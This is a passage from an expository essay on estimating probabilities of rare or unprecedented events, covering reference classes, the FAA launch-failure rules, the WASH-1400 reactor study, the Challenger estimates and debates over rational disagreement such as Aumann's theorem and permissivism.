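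Zabell concludes that the rule is far from arbitrary, but using it still requires choosing a value for θ. After 100 observations, the probability of a new kind is about 1% if θ is 1 and 9% if θ is 10. For any fixed θ, the probability is also the same whether the 100 animals belonged to one species or to 100, although seeing 100 species should give us more reason to expect another. Someone unsure about θ could learn about it from the number of species seen.

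The rule also needs a series of observations. For a catastrophe caused by a technology that nobody has invented yet, we could apply the rule to inventions and estimate the chance that the next one is of a new kind, but we still wouldn't know how likely a new kind of invention is to be catastrophic.

### When nobody would be left to notice

Our survival may be weak evidence of safety if nobody would be left to observe the alternative. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title phrase for the possible histories that we can't find in our past because we wouldn't exist if they had happened. In their simplest model, a huge volcanic eruption had a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and humans had a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption and five have survivors of one, so only five of the 55 inhabited worlds (9%) have an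 eruption in their past. If an eruption would certainly kill everyone, no inhabited world has one in its past, however high the risk, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates of such risks deserve no confidence. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence about the risk. If the chance of an eruption were 1% instead of 50%, about 99 of the 100 worlds would be inhabited instead of 55, so someone who doesn't know the chance should take survival as a sign that it is low. Thomas argues that over a long record this cancels out the distortion, so the observed rate is a good guide to the true one. The dispute is largely about whether we can count our own survival as evidence or have to take it for granted. Thomas's view seems closer to how we reason elsewhere, since a person who has pointed a gun at their own head and pulled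 the trigger fifty times should conclude that it probably isn't loaded, even though they couldn't have lived to observe anything else.

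## How does background knowledge change the number?

The probability of an event given background knowledge, P(E | K), can change when K changes, even if nothing about the event does. For example, the FAA's draft guidance gives figures for 67 flights, each the first or second flight of a new vehicle by a new operator, of which 19 failed. Someone who knows only that a flight belongs to this class might give it a 28% probability of failure. The agency then split the flights into three groups, based on whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new. In the riskiest group, 10 of 14 flights failed, so learning that a flight belongs to it raises the probability to 71%. In the other two groups, the failure rates were 15% and 19%.

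Background knowledge affects an estimate in four main ways. We may know the event's chance or frequency, know how similar cases turned out, understand the steps that would lead to the event, or have data on near misses and other related events.

### Known chances and frequencies

Someone who is certain that a coin is fair should have a credence of 1/2 that it will land heads. The American philosopher David Lewis turned this into a general rule in 1980 and called it the Principal Principle. If A is any admissible evidence, then:

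P(E | the chance of E is *x*, and A) = *x*

Evidence is admissible if it bears on E only by bearing on E's chance. A record of 90 heads in the coin's last 100 tosses would normally be a reason to think it is biased, but it makes no difference to someone already certain that the chance of heads is 1/2. A report from a witness who saw the coin land is inadmissible, because it is evidence about the result itself. Anyone who trusts a witness who says "heads" should believe that the coin landed heads and ignore the 1/2 chance.

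Nobody knows a new rocket's chance of failure, but a person can average the possible values, as the analyst did earlier with failure rates of 10% and 50%. Risk analysts often present their results in a similar way, as a set of possible frequencies with a probability for each. The US National Academies call this form "probability of frequency".

Background knowledge can override a frequency more easily than it can override a chance. Suppose 10% of first flights fail, and an inspector finds a crack in this rocket's fuel line. In David Lewis's theory, facts about the past are normally admissible because the present chance already depends on them, so this rocket's chance of failure already reflects the crack. But the 10% is an average over rockets that mostly had no such crack, so anyone who knows about the crack needs a different number.

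### Similar cases

Under the US launch rule, section 450.131 in the eCFR, an operator estimates the failure probability of a vehicle with fewer than two flights from the record of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once a vehicle has two or more flights, the estimate must account for all of them "in a statistically valid manner". The operator must also divide the total probability among the phases of flight and the ways of failing, so that the division fits both the record of similar vehicles and the developer's own earlier flights and tests.

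The rule doesn't define "similar circumstances". The draft guidance, which the FAA released for comment in August 2025, suggests comparing the vehicles' designs, the maturity of their technology, how rigorously their makers tested them, and the makers' experience and safety practices. An operator can give each past flight a weight from 0, for irrelevant, to 1, for fully comparable. For example, if 4 of 20 past flights failed and all 20 get a weight of 0.5, they count as 2 failures in 10 flights. If the new rocket then fails once in its first three flights, the estimate becomes 3 in 13, or 23%.

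An analyst can easily reach a convenient answer by choosing the weights and groupings. The FAA therefore asks for a logical reason for each grouping and a check that the groups really differ. In its example, the riskiest group is clearly distinct, but the other two are too alike to separate. Combining those two gives 9 failures in 53 flights, or 17%.

### From similar flights to one rocket

An analyst can start from similar flights and then adjust for what is known about a particular rocket. All the numbers in this example are invented. Five of ten comparable first flights failed, so with a uniform prior, Laplace's rule gives a failure probability of (5 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 1/2. The analyst then takes three facts into account:

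| What the analyst knows | Likelihood ratio | Odds of failure | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of ten comparable flights failed | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The maker is experienced | 1/2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| The engine passed a full test | 1/2 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The separation system is untried | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

A likelihood ratio of 1/2 for experience means that experienced makers are half as common among failed first flights as among successful ones. They might make up 30% of the failures and 60% of the successes. Sometimes there is enough data to estimate such a ratio. In the FAA's figures, the riskiest group contains 10 of the 19 failures and 4 of the 48 successes, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 6.3. With only ten comparable flights, the ratios have to be based mostly on judgment.

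Like the uniform prior, any prior that treats failure and success alike gives 50% here. But a prior equivalent to one failure in ten earlier flights would give 6/20, or 30%, and the three adjustments would then lower the probability to 18%.

The most doubtful assumption is that we can multiply the three ratios. This is correct if the three facts are independent among rockets that fail and also among rockets that succeed. But experienced makers probably pass engine tests more often than beginners. If they always pass, we learn nothing new from the test result once we know that the maker is experienced. Its likelihood ratio should then be 1 instead of 1/2, which makes the final probability 50%.

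Counting one fact twice is a similar mistake. If experienced makers built all ten of the comparable rockets, the starting figure of 50% already reflects their experience, so the analyst shouldn't also halve the odds for it. The correct answer is again 50%. The FAA guards against double counting in flight records. For example, if the payload fairing fails while a stage is burning, the operator scores a failure for the fairing and leaves the burn unscored.

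Another common error is to let a detailed story replace the base rate, which is the frequency in comparable cases. An engineer might describe how cold could stiffen a seal in the separation system, jam a latch and send the upper stage tumbling. If a good engineer could tell an equally convincing story of failure about a rocket that will fly perfectly, the story has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the odds, though a test in which the latch jammed should. Each added detail also makes that exact sequence less probable, as with the feminist bank teller.

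### Adding up the parts

The analyst could instead estimate the probability from the rocket's parts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rocket has twenty critical parts, each with a 99% probability of working, and that the flight succeeds only if they all work. If the parts are independent, the probability that all twenty work is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the probability of failure is about 18%.

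This covers only the failures on the analyst's list. If she allows a 20% probability for a failure that nobody listed, the probability of success falls to 0.82 × 0.8, or about 65%, and the probability of failure rises to 35%. Nearly half of that 35% comes from her allowance, which is not based on data about the parts. The result is also sensitive to the 99% assumption, since if each part works 98% of the time, the listed failures alone have a probability of 33%.

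When every part has to work, ignoring dependence between parts tends to make the estimated chance of failure too high. The probability that at least one of the twenty parts fails is 1% if they always fail together and 20% if no two ever fail on the same flight. Assuming independence gives 18%, which is near the top of this range.

When a system has a backup, ignoring dependence between failures can make the estimated chance of losing both units far too low. Two navigation units that each fail once in 100 flights will both fail once in 10,000 flights if they are independent, but up to once in 100 if the same fault can disable both. On the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the same software error shut down both the main unit and its backup, and the rocket was lost.

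The 35% is close to the earlier 33%, but this is weak confirmation because an analyst who had already reached 33% could easily have chosen the allowance to match. A more honest approach is to set the allowance openly by comparing past estimates of this kind with how often the rockets failed. The FAA's draft permits estimates built from parts only if the operator can show they are consistent with flight history. It also warns that a vehicle's real reliability is typically far below its designers' target, at least until the system is very mature.

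### The reactor safety study

The best-known early test of the method by parts was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. The NRC wanted to know the probability that a reactor's core would melt. Commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 200 years (200 reactor-years) without a core melting. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only rates above about 1.5% per reactor per year.

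Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study, which took three years and involved about 60 people. They used two kinds of diagram:

- An **event tree** starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works or fails.
- A **fault tree** starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the broken parts, operator errors and maintenance errors that could cause it.

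The branches of a fault tree meet at "or" gates, where any one cause is enough, and "and" gates, where all the causes have to occur. If the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an "and" gate. For example, if a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that path leads to a melted core once in 100,000 years. At an "or" gate, adding the probabilities is accurate enough when they are small.

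Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of the paths to a core melt and estimated a total of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They thought the true figure could be up to five times higher or lower, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

A panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC and concluded that the method was sound but that a factor of five understated the uncertainty (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The panel couldn't say by how much, or whether the central figure was too high or too low. The study had probably understated failures with a common cause, but it had also not accounted for operators improvising during an accident.

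One of the panel's examples is an estimate of the probability that three neighbouring control rods all fail to enter the reactor core. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion times (0.0001³). If one failure in 100 involved all three rods, the figure would be one in a million. Rasmussen's team took these as lower and upper bounds and used their geometric mean, which is one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues thought the lower bound absurd and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The ordinary average of the same two bounds is about one in two million, which is 500 times higher than the geometric mean.

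Lewis and colleagues accepted the study's use of subjective probabilities as necessary. Engineers had supplied them for individual steps they knew well, rather than simply guessing the probability of a core melt. The panel was more worried about steps with no experience behind them, such as the failure of the steel vessel around the core. It also pointed out that no one can prove a list of accident sequences is complete. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever establish with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

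Science Applications, Inc., a contractor, disagreed with the panel about the central figure. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the figure was most likely 12 times too high and could hardly be more than four times too low. But the contractor agreed that the error range was too narrow, most likely by a factor of 13.

In March 1979, six months after the panel reported, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Apostolakis, a specialist in nuclear risk, counts this as the only core-damage event in 3,839 reactor-years at US plants of this general type. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000, we would expect about 0.2 events, with about a 17% chance of at least one. At the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, we would expect about one event. The accident is therefore mild evidence that the 1 in 20,000 figure was too low.

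Apostolakis rejects using this record to estimate the risk at today's reactors. Regulators and operators made major changes after Three Mile Island, so the reactors before and after it are not exchangeable. This is a good objection for current plants, but it doesn't support the 1975 estimate. If later reactors were safer, the combined record understates the risk at the earlier ones.

The study did better at identifying which accidents mattered. It found that small leaks of coolant, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk. The 1978 panel complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. At Three Mile Island, a routine disturbance led to a leak through a stuck valve, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

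### Near misses

Analysts can also learn about rare accidents from events that could have led to one but didn't. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, an NRC study published in 1982 screened 19,400 reports from US plants and identified 52 significant events between 1969 and 1979. In this kind of study, analysts estimate the probability that each event would have led to core damage, add up those probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years. For example, ten events with a probability of 1 in 100 each add up to a tenth of an accident. Over 1,000 reactor-years, that gives a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

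In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used such events to estimate the risk, mainly at second-generation Western plants. They found major improvements since Three Mile Island, and a recent rate similar to those from fault-tree studies. The agreement is encouraging, but the two methods aren't fully independent, because they borrowed elements of those studies.

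A failed test can serve the same purpose. A test at a US-designed reactor in Germany showed that the reactor's emergency shutdown system didn't work. The NRC's staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years, or about 0.0015 per year. If operators test the system monthly, a fault lasts about two weeks on average before they find it. The probability that the system is broken when needed is therefore about 0.0015 × 2/52, or 1 in 17,000. Lewis and colleagues preferred this analysis to the one in WASH-1400, whose estimate was four to five times lower.

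The FAA's draft allows operators to count some near misses as partial failures. Suppose a booster is lost after landing because of a fuel leak that could have destroyed it during either of two earlier engine burns. The operator may then record half a failure and half a success for each burn, so the leak counts against both burns but adds only one failure in total.

### When one vote decides an election

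Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events that Have Never Occurred*, estimated the probability that a single vote decides a US presidential election, which has never happened. With minor exceptions, the candidate who wins a state gets all its electoral votes. For one person's vote to decide the election, the other votes in the state must therefore be tied or one short of a tie, and the state must then decide the national result:

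P(vote decides) = P(state is tied) × P(state decides the election | state is tied)

This calculation doesn't assume that the two conditions are independent, because the second probability already takes the tie as given.

Gelman and colleagues obtained both probabilities from a forecasting model fitted to the elections from 1948 to 1988. Its inputs included polls from two months before the election, the president's approval rating, economic growth and each state's past votes. The model also allowed for forecasting errors. Outside the South, these were typically about 2.5 percentage points for the whole country, another 2.5 for a region and 3.5 for a single state, for a combined error of about 5 points.

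Suppose the forecast for a state with 2 million voters is an even split. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the result has about an 8% probability of falling within half a point of 50%. That range contains about 20,000 possible vote counts, so the probability of an exact tie is about 0.08/20,000, or 1 in 250,000.

For the second probability, Gelman and colleagues added the tie to the data as if it had already happened, refitted the model and simulated the other states 1,250 times. They did this because a tie in one state is evidence about the others. Utah is strongly Republican, so a tie there would suggest that the Democrats were winning easily elsewhere and didn't need Utah. If the state in our example would decide the election in 1 in 40 simulations, the probability that a single vote there decides it is 1 in 10 million.

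That is about what they found for most states in 1992. The probability was higher in Vermont, at 1 in 3.5 million. For the landslides of 1964, 1972 and 1984, it was around 1 in hundreds of millions, although they trusted those exact figures less. A rough check against past results gave 1 in 25 million for a medium-sized state, averaged over close elections and landslides.

Earlier researchers had often treated voters as if each one tossed a coin. With 160,000 voters, which was about the turnout in the smallest state in 1992, coin tosses would rarely move the result by more than a quarter of a point. The state-level errors in the real forecasts were about 3 points. The two assumptions give very different probabilities of a tie:

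| Expected share of the vote | Independent coin tosses | Forecast error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 51% | less than 1 in a trillion | 1 in 13,000 |

The coin-toss model makes a tie much too likely if the expected result is exactly even, and practically impossible if it is one point away, because it wrongly treats voters' choices as independent. A scandal or a recession can move thousands of voters in the same direction, so their choices don't average out as coin tosses would.

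The forecast also depends on what the forecaster knows. Better information usually makes one candidate a clearer favourite, which lowers the probability of a tie, but information confirming that a state is evenly divided raises it. A voter in June and a voter on election morning can therefore assign different probabilities to the same tie without either making a mistake.

Gelman and colleagues also looked at 20,597 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992. The winning margin was under 1,000 votes in 585 of them, under 100 in 49 and under 10 in six. These counts are roughly proportional to the margin, at about half an election per vote. Extending the pattern to a single vote gives a probability of about 0.5/20,597, or 1 in 41,000, that one vote decides a randomly chosen House election. The extrapolation is convincing because a tie differs from a ten-vote margin only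 in degree. With reactors, by contrast, analysts need a model of the plant to judge how close a stuck valve came to causing a meltdown.

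## Why can two rational people give different probabilities?

Many disagreements about probability come from differences in what people know. In an example from Queen Mary University of London, Norman is confident that the football club Spurs will win the 2011 FA Cup because he knows the team and its record. Alan is much more doubtful because he has heard that the club will have to sell its best players in 2009. But they might still disagree if they had the same background knowledge, and it is harder to see how both could then be rational.

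People with the same knowledge can disagree because they have different priors. They can also disagree about the likelihoods, meaning how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

To find out whether a dispute is only about information, we can ask whether the people would agree if they told each other everything they knew. Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors*, show that checking people two at a time can be misleading. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are trying to identify a metal, and each has narrowed it down to three possibilities:

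| | Platinum | Iron | Bismuth | Another metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | aluminium, 0.5 |
| Ben | – | 0.2 | 0.3 | copper, 0.5 |
| Cleo | 0.3 | – | 0.2 | gold, 0.5 |

Any two of them would agree once they pooled their information, because only one metal is on both their lists. But no single prior could have led to all three sets of credences, because it would have to make iron more probable than platinum to match Ana's, bismuth more probable than iron to match Ben's, and platinum more probable than bismuth to match Cleo's. This conflict can arise only if no metal is on all three lists, so at least one person must have ruled out the right answer.

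### Two engineers and a hidden flaw

In an invented example, two engineers have read the same file on a new rocket. Maria thinks there is a 1% probability that the design has a hidden flaw, and Tom thinks there is a 20% probability. They agree about the likelihoods, so they multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio when a test result comes in:

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1% (1 to 99) | 20% (1 to 4) |
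| After a result 10 times likelier if the flaw exists | 9% (10 to 99) | 71% (10 to 4) |
| After a result 1,000 times likelier if the flaw exists | 91% (1,000 to 99) | 99.6% (1,000 to 4) |

Tom's odds are about 25 times Maria's in every row, and no evidence can change that while they agree about the likelihoods. Very strong evidence brings their percentages together only because it pushes both towards 100%. The weaker result widens the gap from 19 percentage points to 62. If their company postpones a launch whenever a flaw is more likely than not, both would have launched before the test, but after the weaker result Tom would postpone and Maria would still launch.

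They would be even further apart if they also disagreed about the likelihoods. If Maria thought the result was only twice as likely given a flaw, and Tom thought it was 20 times as likely, she would end up at 2% and he at 83%.

Three independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would together give a ratio of 1,000. But tests of a single design often rely on the same assumptions, so they are rarely independent. Some flaws also show up only in flight. For a one-off event, the evidence that could settle the disagreement often comes from the event itself.

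### The Challenger estimates

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the accident commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from NASA's management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

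Part of the dispute was about the reference class. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that these rockets were unmanned, and that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

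They also disagreed about what the evidence meant. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints, in one case to a depth of a third of the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. He wrote that if the expected load cracks a bridge's beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

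The disagreement can be about likelihoods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous joint erodes on half of its flights and a sound one on only 1%, and that a dangerous joint survives 90% of the flights on which it erodes. Erosion alone is 50 times more likely if the joint is dangerous. A safe landing reduces that ratio to 45, so the evidence still points strongly to danger. The officials gave the safe landings far too much weight and the erosion far too little.

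The thousandfold gap between the managers' and engineers' estimates is not a good example of rational people disagreeing about the same evidence. Feynman suspected that management had exaggerated the shuttle's reliability, in which case the 1 in 100,000 figure may not have been anyone's credence. In a passage that Laboratorium (2003) quotes, he also considered that managers might have sincerely believed their figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. In that case, the managers probably lacked some of the engineers' evidence.

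The estimates for the shuttle's main engines are a better example, because engineers also disagreed with each other. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the probability of failure at 1 in 10,000. Those at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three times in the second. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which is enough running time for 500 missions. That gave him 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems. Someone who expected the more recent failure rate to continue would predict six failures in the same time, or about 1 in 83. Both readings of the record seem defensible, but an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is much harder to justify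 from it.

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all be safe. If it was 1 in 100,000, management's figure, 24 safe flights were almost certain. The clean record therefore favoured management's figure, but only by a factor of about 1.3. The loss of Challenger was 1,000 times more likely on the engineers' figure. Someone who considered only these two figures, and was 99% sure of management's just before the launch, should have been 91% sure of the engineers' after the loss.

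### Does the same evidence allow only one answer?

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence allows exactly one rational credence, and permissivism is the view that it sometimes allows more than one. Roger White and Richard Feldman are prominent defenders of uniqueness. Smith (2023) points out in *Permissivism* that permissivism is the more modest claim, since a single exception would refute uniqueness. Permissivists can still agree that everyone should give a fair coin a 1/2 probability of landing heads. Subjective Bayesianism is permissive because it allows people to start from different priors.

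One argument for permissivism is that uniqueness is too demanding. Smith asks whether only one credence is rational for the claim that scientists will bring back the Tasmanian tiger before 2035. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that general principles, such as matching your credence to known chances, can't produce an exact number for most claims. If so, defenders of uniqueness have to accept a vast number of unexplained facts about which credence is right. They can reply that the rational response is often a range, or look for rules that would select a single prior, but both proposals have problems.

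The difficulty is greater for one-off events, because people have to choose a reference class. Parisien, a surgeon, argues that clinical evidence doesn't determine a single rational prior for a patient, since there can be more than one defensible choice of past patients to compare that patient with. Two surgeons could then give the same operation different chances of success without either being wrong about the evidence.

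A defender of uniqueness might say that the surgeons have different evidence because each remembers different patients. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman made a similar point about jurors, who hear the same testimony but bring different experiences to it. Schoenfield doubts that this explains every case. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, though their evidence comes mostly from books and papers that all of them can read. They may differ in what else they know, such as the layout of grocery stores in Ohio, but that isn't relevant to the dispute. This reply is good for palaeontologists but weaker for surgeons and engineers, whose experience of earlier cases is relevant and hard to put into words.

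*QBism, Polishing Some Points* (December 2025) includes an exchange about whether all of a person's experience together would determine a single probability. (QBism is an interpretation of quantum mechanics that treats quantum probabilities as personal credences.) One side argues that it would, because people have nothing else to go on. The reply is that nobody ever has a complete account of their own experience and beliefs, so assigning a probability always involves a "leap of faith". That is a reason to doubt that people could find the uniquely rational probability, but a defender of uniqueness can still say that it exists.

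In White's best-known argument against permissivism, you have no evidence about whether a rocket has a flaw, and you take one of two pills at random. One makes you believe the rocket has a flaw, and the other makes you believe it doesn't. Once you remember how you got your belief, you should give it up. White argues that a permissivist is in the same position, because if the evidence makes both beliefs equally rational, studying it seems no more likely to lead you to the truth than taking a pill.

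Schoenfield replies that people evaluate evidence using epistemic standards, which for a Bayesian are their priors and likelihoods. Having a set of standards involves thinking that they are a good guide to the truth. If a pill changed only your belief, the new belief might be poorly supported by your standards. If it changed your standards too, you would end up with standards that you now consider less reliable.

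Under the Brier score, for example, lower scores are better. Maria, whose credence is 1%, expects a score of 0.0099 for her own estimate and 0.046 for Tom's. Tom, whose credence is 20%, expects 0.16 for his own and 0.196 for Maria's. Each therefore has a reason to keep their own estimate, even if each thinks the other is equally rational.

Schoenfield accepts that Maria has no reason, independent of her own standards, to trust them more than Tom's, but adds that a defender of uniqueness has no independent reason either for thinking that their standards are the only rational ones. This seems right, but some of the difficulty remains. A defender of uniqueness can say that Tom has misjudged the evidence, whereas Maria has to say that he responded to it perfectly rationally and is still likely to be less accurate than she is. Smith reports that the philosopher David Christensen finds this odd,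 because it implies that Maria has some route to accurate beliefs besides responding rationally to her evidence.

Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec defend permissivism without assuming that people prefer their own standards. They imagine ten people in a room who have the same evidence but different methods of reasoning. On every question, nine reach the right answer and one the wrong answer. Nobody can predict who will be wrong, and each person is wrong 10% of the time. It seems rational for each of them to believe the answer their own method gives, so on every question somebody rationally disagrees with the rest.

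Smith objects that this stops working when people compare answers. If you learn only that one other person in the room, chosen at random, disagrees with you, your confidence should fall from 90% to 50%, and so should theirs, because each of you had the same 1/10 chance of being the one who was wrong. Maria and Tom can't reason this way unless they know how reliable their methods are, and they may each have a record on few similar designs.

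Defenders of uniqueness also object that permissivism lets people switch between beliefs whenever they like. Elizabeth Jackson and Greta LaFore, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, reply that a person's evidence may leave several options open even if their evidence and standards together leave only one. Biologists with the same fossils disagree about whether the plates on a Stegosaurus's back were for temperature control, defence or recognition by other members of its species, but a biologist with settled standards may still have only one rational view. Likewise, Maria can't move to 20% just because Tom's credence is permissible.

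In a more recent challenge, *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* argues that permissivists can't explain why some cases allow rational disagreement, or how much they allow. If 1% and 20% are both acceptable for the hidden flaw, what about 0.01% and 90%? A strict subjective Bayesian will accept any coherent credence, but most permissivists want some limits. Ginger Schultheis argues that limits cause another problem. If you aren't sure exactly where they are, a credence near the edge might be irrational, so it seems better to move towards the middle. Bradley (2021), in *Uniqueness and Modesty*, thinks that permissivists can block this argument and that the dispute depends on whether we should be certain that our own credences are rational.

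### Agreeing to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out some of these disagreements. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

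The earlier fuel valve example shows how this can work. Alice and Bob both start with odds of 1 to 9 that the valve is defective. Alice sees the abnormal reading, which has a likelihood ratio of 6, and her credence rises to 40%. Bob sees the result of an independent test, which is half as likely if the valve is defective as if it is not, and his credence falls to about 5%. They then tell each other their credences but not their results. If each knows the other's prior and how the tests work, Alice can infer Bob's result from his 5%, and Bob can infer Alice's from her 40%. Both now have odds of 1/9 × 6 × 1/2, which is 1 to 3, so they agree on 25%.

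The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows" (quoted in Econlib, 2015). In more complicated cases, two people might have to exchange credences several times before they agree.

To prove the theorem, suppose it were common knowledge that Alice's credence was 30% and Bob's was 40%, and let C be everything that is common knowledge between them. Alice may have any of several pieces of private evidence that are consistent with C, but each must lead her to 30%, or her credence would not be common knowledge. So if we average over them, her prior must give the event a probability of 30% given C. By the same reasoning, Bob's prior must give it 40% given C. If they have the same prior, this is a contradiction.

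If Maria and Tom have different priors, they could tell each other everything they know about the rocket, make their credences common knowledge, and still have credences of 1% and 20%. Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior, so it doesn't show that they are irrational unless there is a separate reason why rational people must have the same prior. Defenders of uniqueness believe there is such a reason, but strict subjective Bayesians don't.

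The other assumptions are also strong. For example, the proof requires common knowledge that both people update by Bayes' rule and only on true information. Perfect common knowledge isn't essential, though. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) discusses a weaker condition that Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced, in which people need only believe things, including things about each other's beliefs, to degree *p* or more. Zvika Neeman showed that their posteriors can then differ by at most 1 − *p*, which is five percentage points if *p* is 0.95.

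Two people with the same prior and the same information may still reach different probabilities if the information is itself about probabilities. In an example from *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), two policymakers start with the same probabilities for three outcomes (40%, 30% and 30%). A scientific panel then tells them that the true probabilities are one of two other sets. Each policymaker adopts the set closer to the prior, but they measure closeness differently, so one gives the first outcome 33.5% and the other gives it 30%. They can't choose between the sets using Bayes' rule alone, because their prior covered only the three outcomes and assigned no probability to what the panel might report.

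### Agreement in the long run

Subjective Bayesians often answer worries about differing priors by noting that evidence tends to reduce the differences. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. If two people watch the same endless series of events, update by Bayes' rule, and agree at the start about which events are possible, then both should be certain that their credences about the rest of the series will eventually become arbitrarily close.

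Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain that the theorem's essential condition is agreement about what is possible. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states the condition more exactly. If a second person gives probability 0 to every event that the first person does, the second should be certain that their opinions will merge. For both to be certain, they must give probability 0 to exactly the same events.

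This is stronger than it sounds, because it applies to events that depend on the entire infinite series. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, and another has a uniform prior over its possible biases. Both give every finite sequence of heads and tails a positive probability. But the second person gives probability 0 to the limiting frequency of heads being exactly one-half, just as a random point on a line segment has probability 0 of being its exact midpoint. If the coin is fair, their probabilities for the next toss will converge, but they will never agree about the limiting frequency.

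Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related theorem in 1982 for hypotheses stated in a formal language. The theorem assumes that people give probability 0 to the same statements and that the evidence eventually distinguishes any two possible worlds the language can describe. Under these conditions, people's credences converge on each other and on the truth, except in a set of cases to which they give probability 0.

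We can't tell from these theorems how long agreement will take. Suppose two analysts disagree about the failure rate of a new type of rocket. One has a prior equivalent to one failure in 100 imaginary flights, and the other has a prior equivalent to 20 failures in 100. Their credences that the next flight will fail are 1% and 20%. After *n* real flights with *s* failures, their credences are (1 + *s*)/(100 + *n*) and (20 + *s*)/(100 + *n*), so they always differ by 19/(100 + *n*). It takes 100 flights to halve the initial gap of 19 percentage points, and 1,800 flights to reduce it to one point. The decision whether to launch the first flight has to be made while the gap is still 19 points.

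### When evidence drives people apart

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, reject the idea that rational people who learn the same evidence must resolve their disagreements, which they call the optimistic thesis about learning. They show that such people's probabilities can even move in opposite directions. *Change My View?* (2026), a paper on persuasion in online discussions, traces the formal case for the optimistic thesis to the theorems of Aumann and of Blackwell and Dubins.

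In one of their examples, two polling experts give these probabilities of winning an election to four candidates, two from each party:

| | Candidate 1 (party A) | Candidate 2 (party A) | Candidate 3 (party B) | Candidate 4 (party B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second expert | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The first expert gives party A a 42% chance of winning, and the second gives it 58%. They then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their parties' primaries, so one of these two must win the election. The first expert's credence in a win for party A falls to 33%, and the second's rises to 67%. The first thinks party A has chosen its weaker candidate, while the second thinks it has chosen its stronger one.

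Nielsen and Stewart prove that evidence moves two people's credences further apart in this way exactly when its likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower credence and above 1 for the other. Here the ratios are 0.7 and about 1.4. Maria and Tom's disagreement grew after the weaker test result, but both became more confident that there was a flaw, so this was not polarisation in Nielsen and Stewart's sense.

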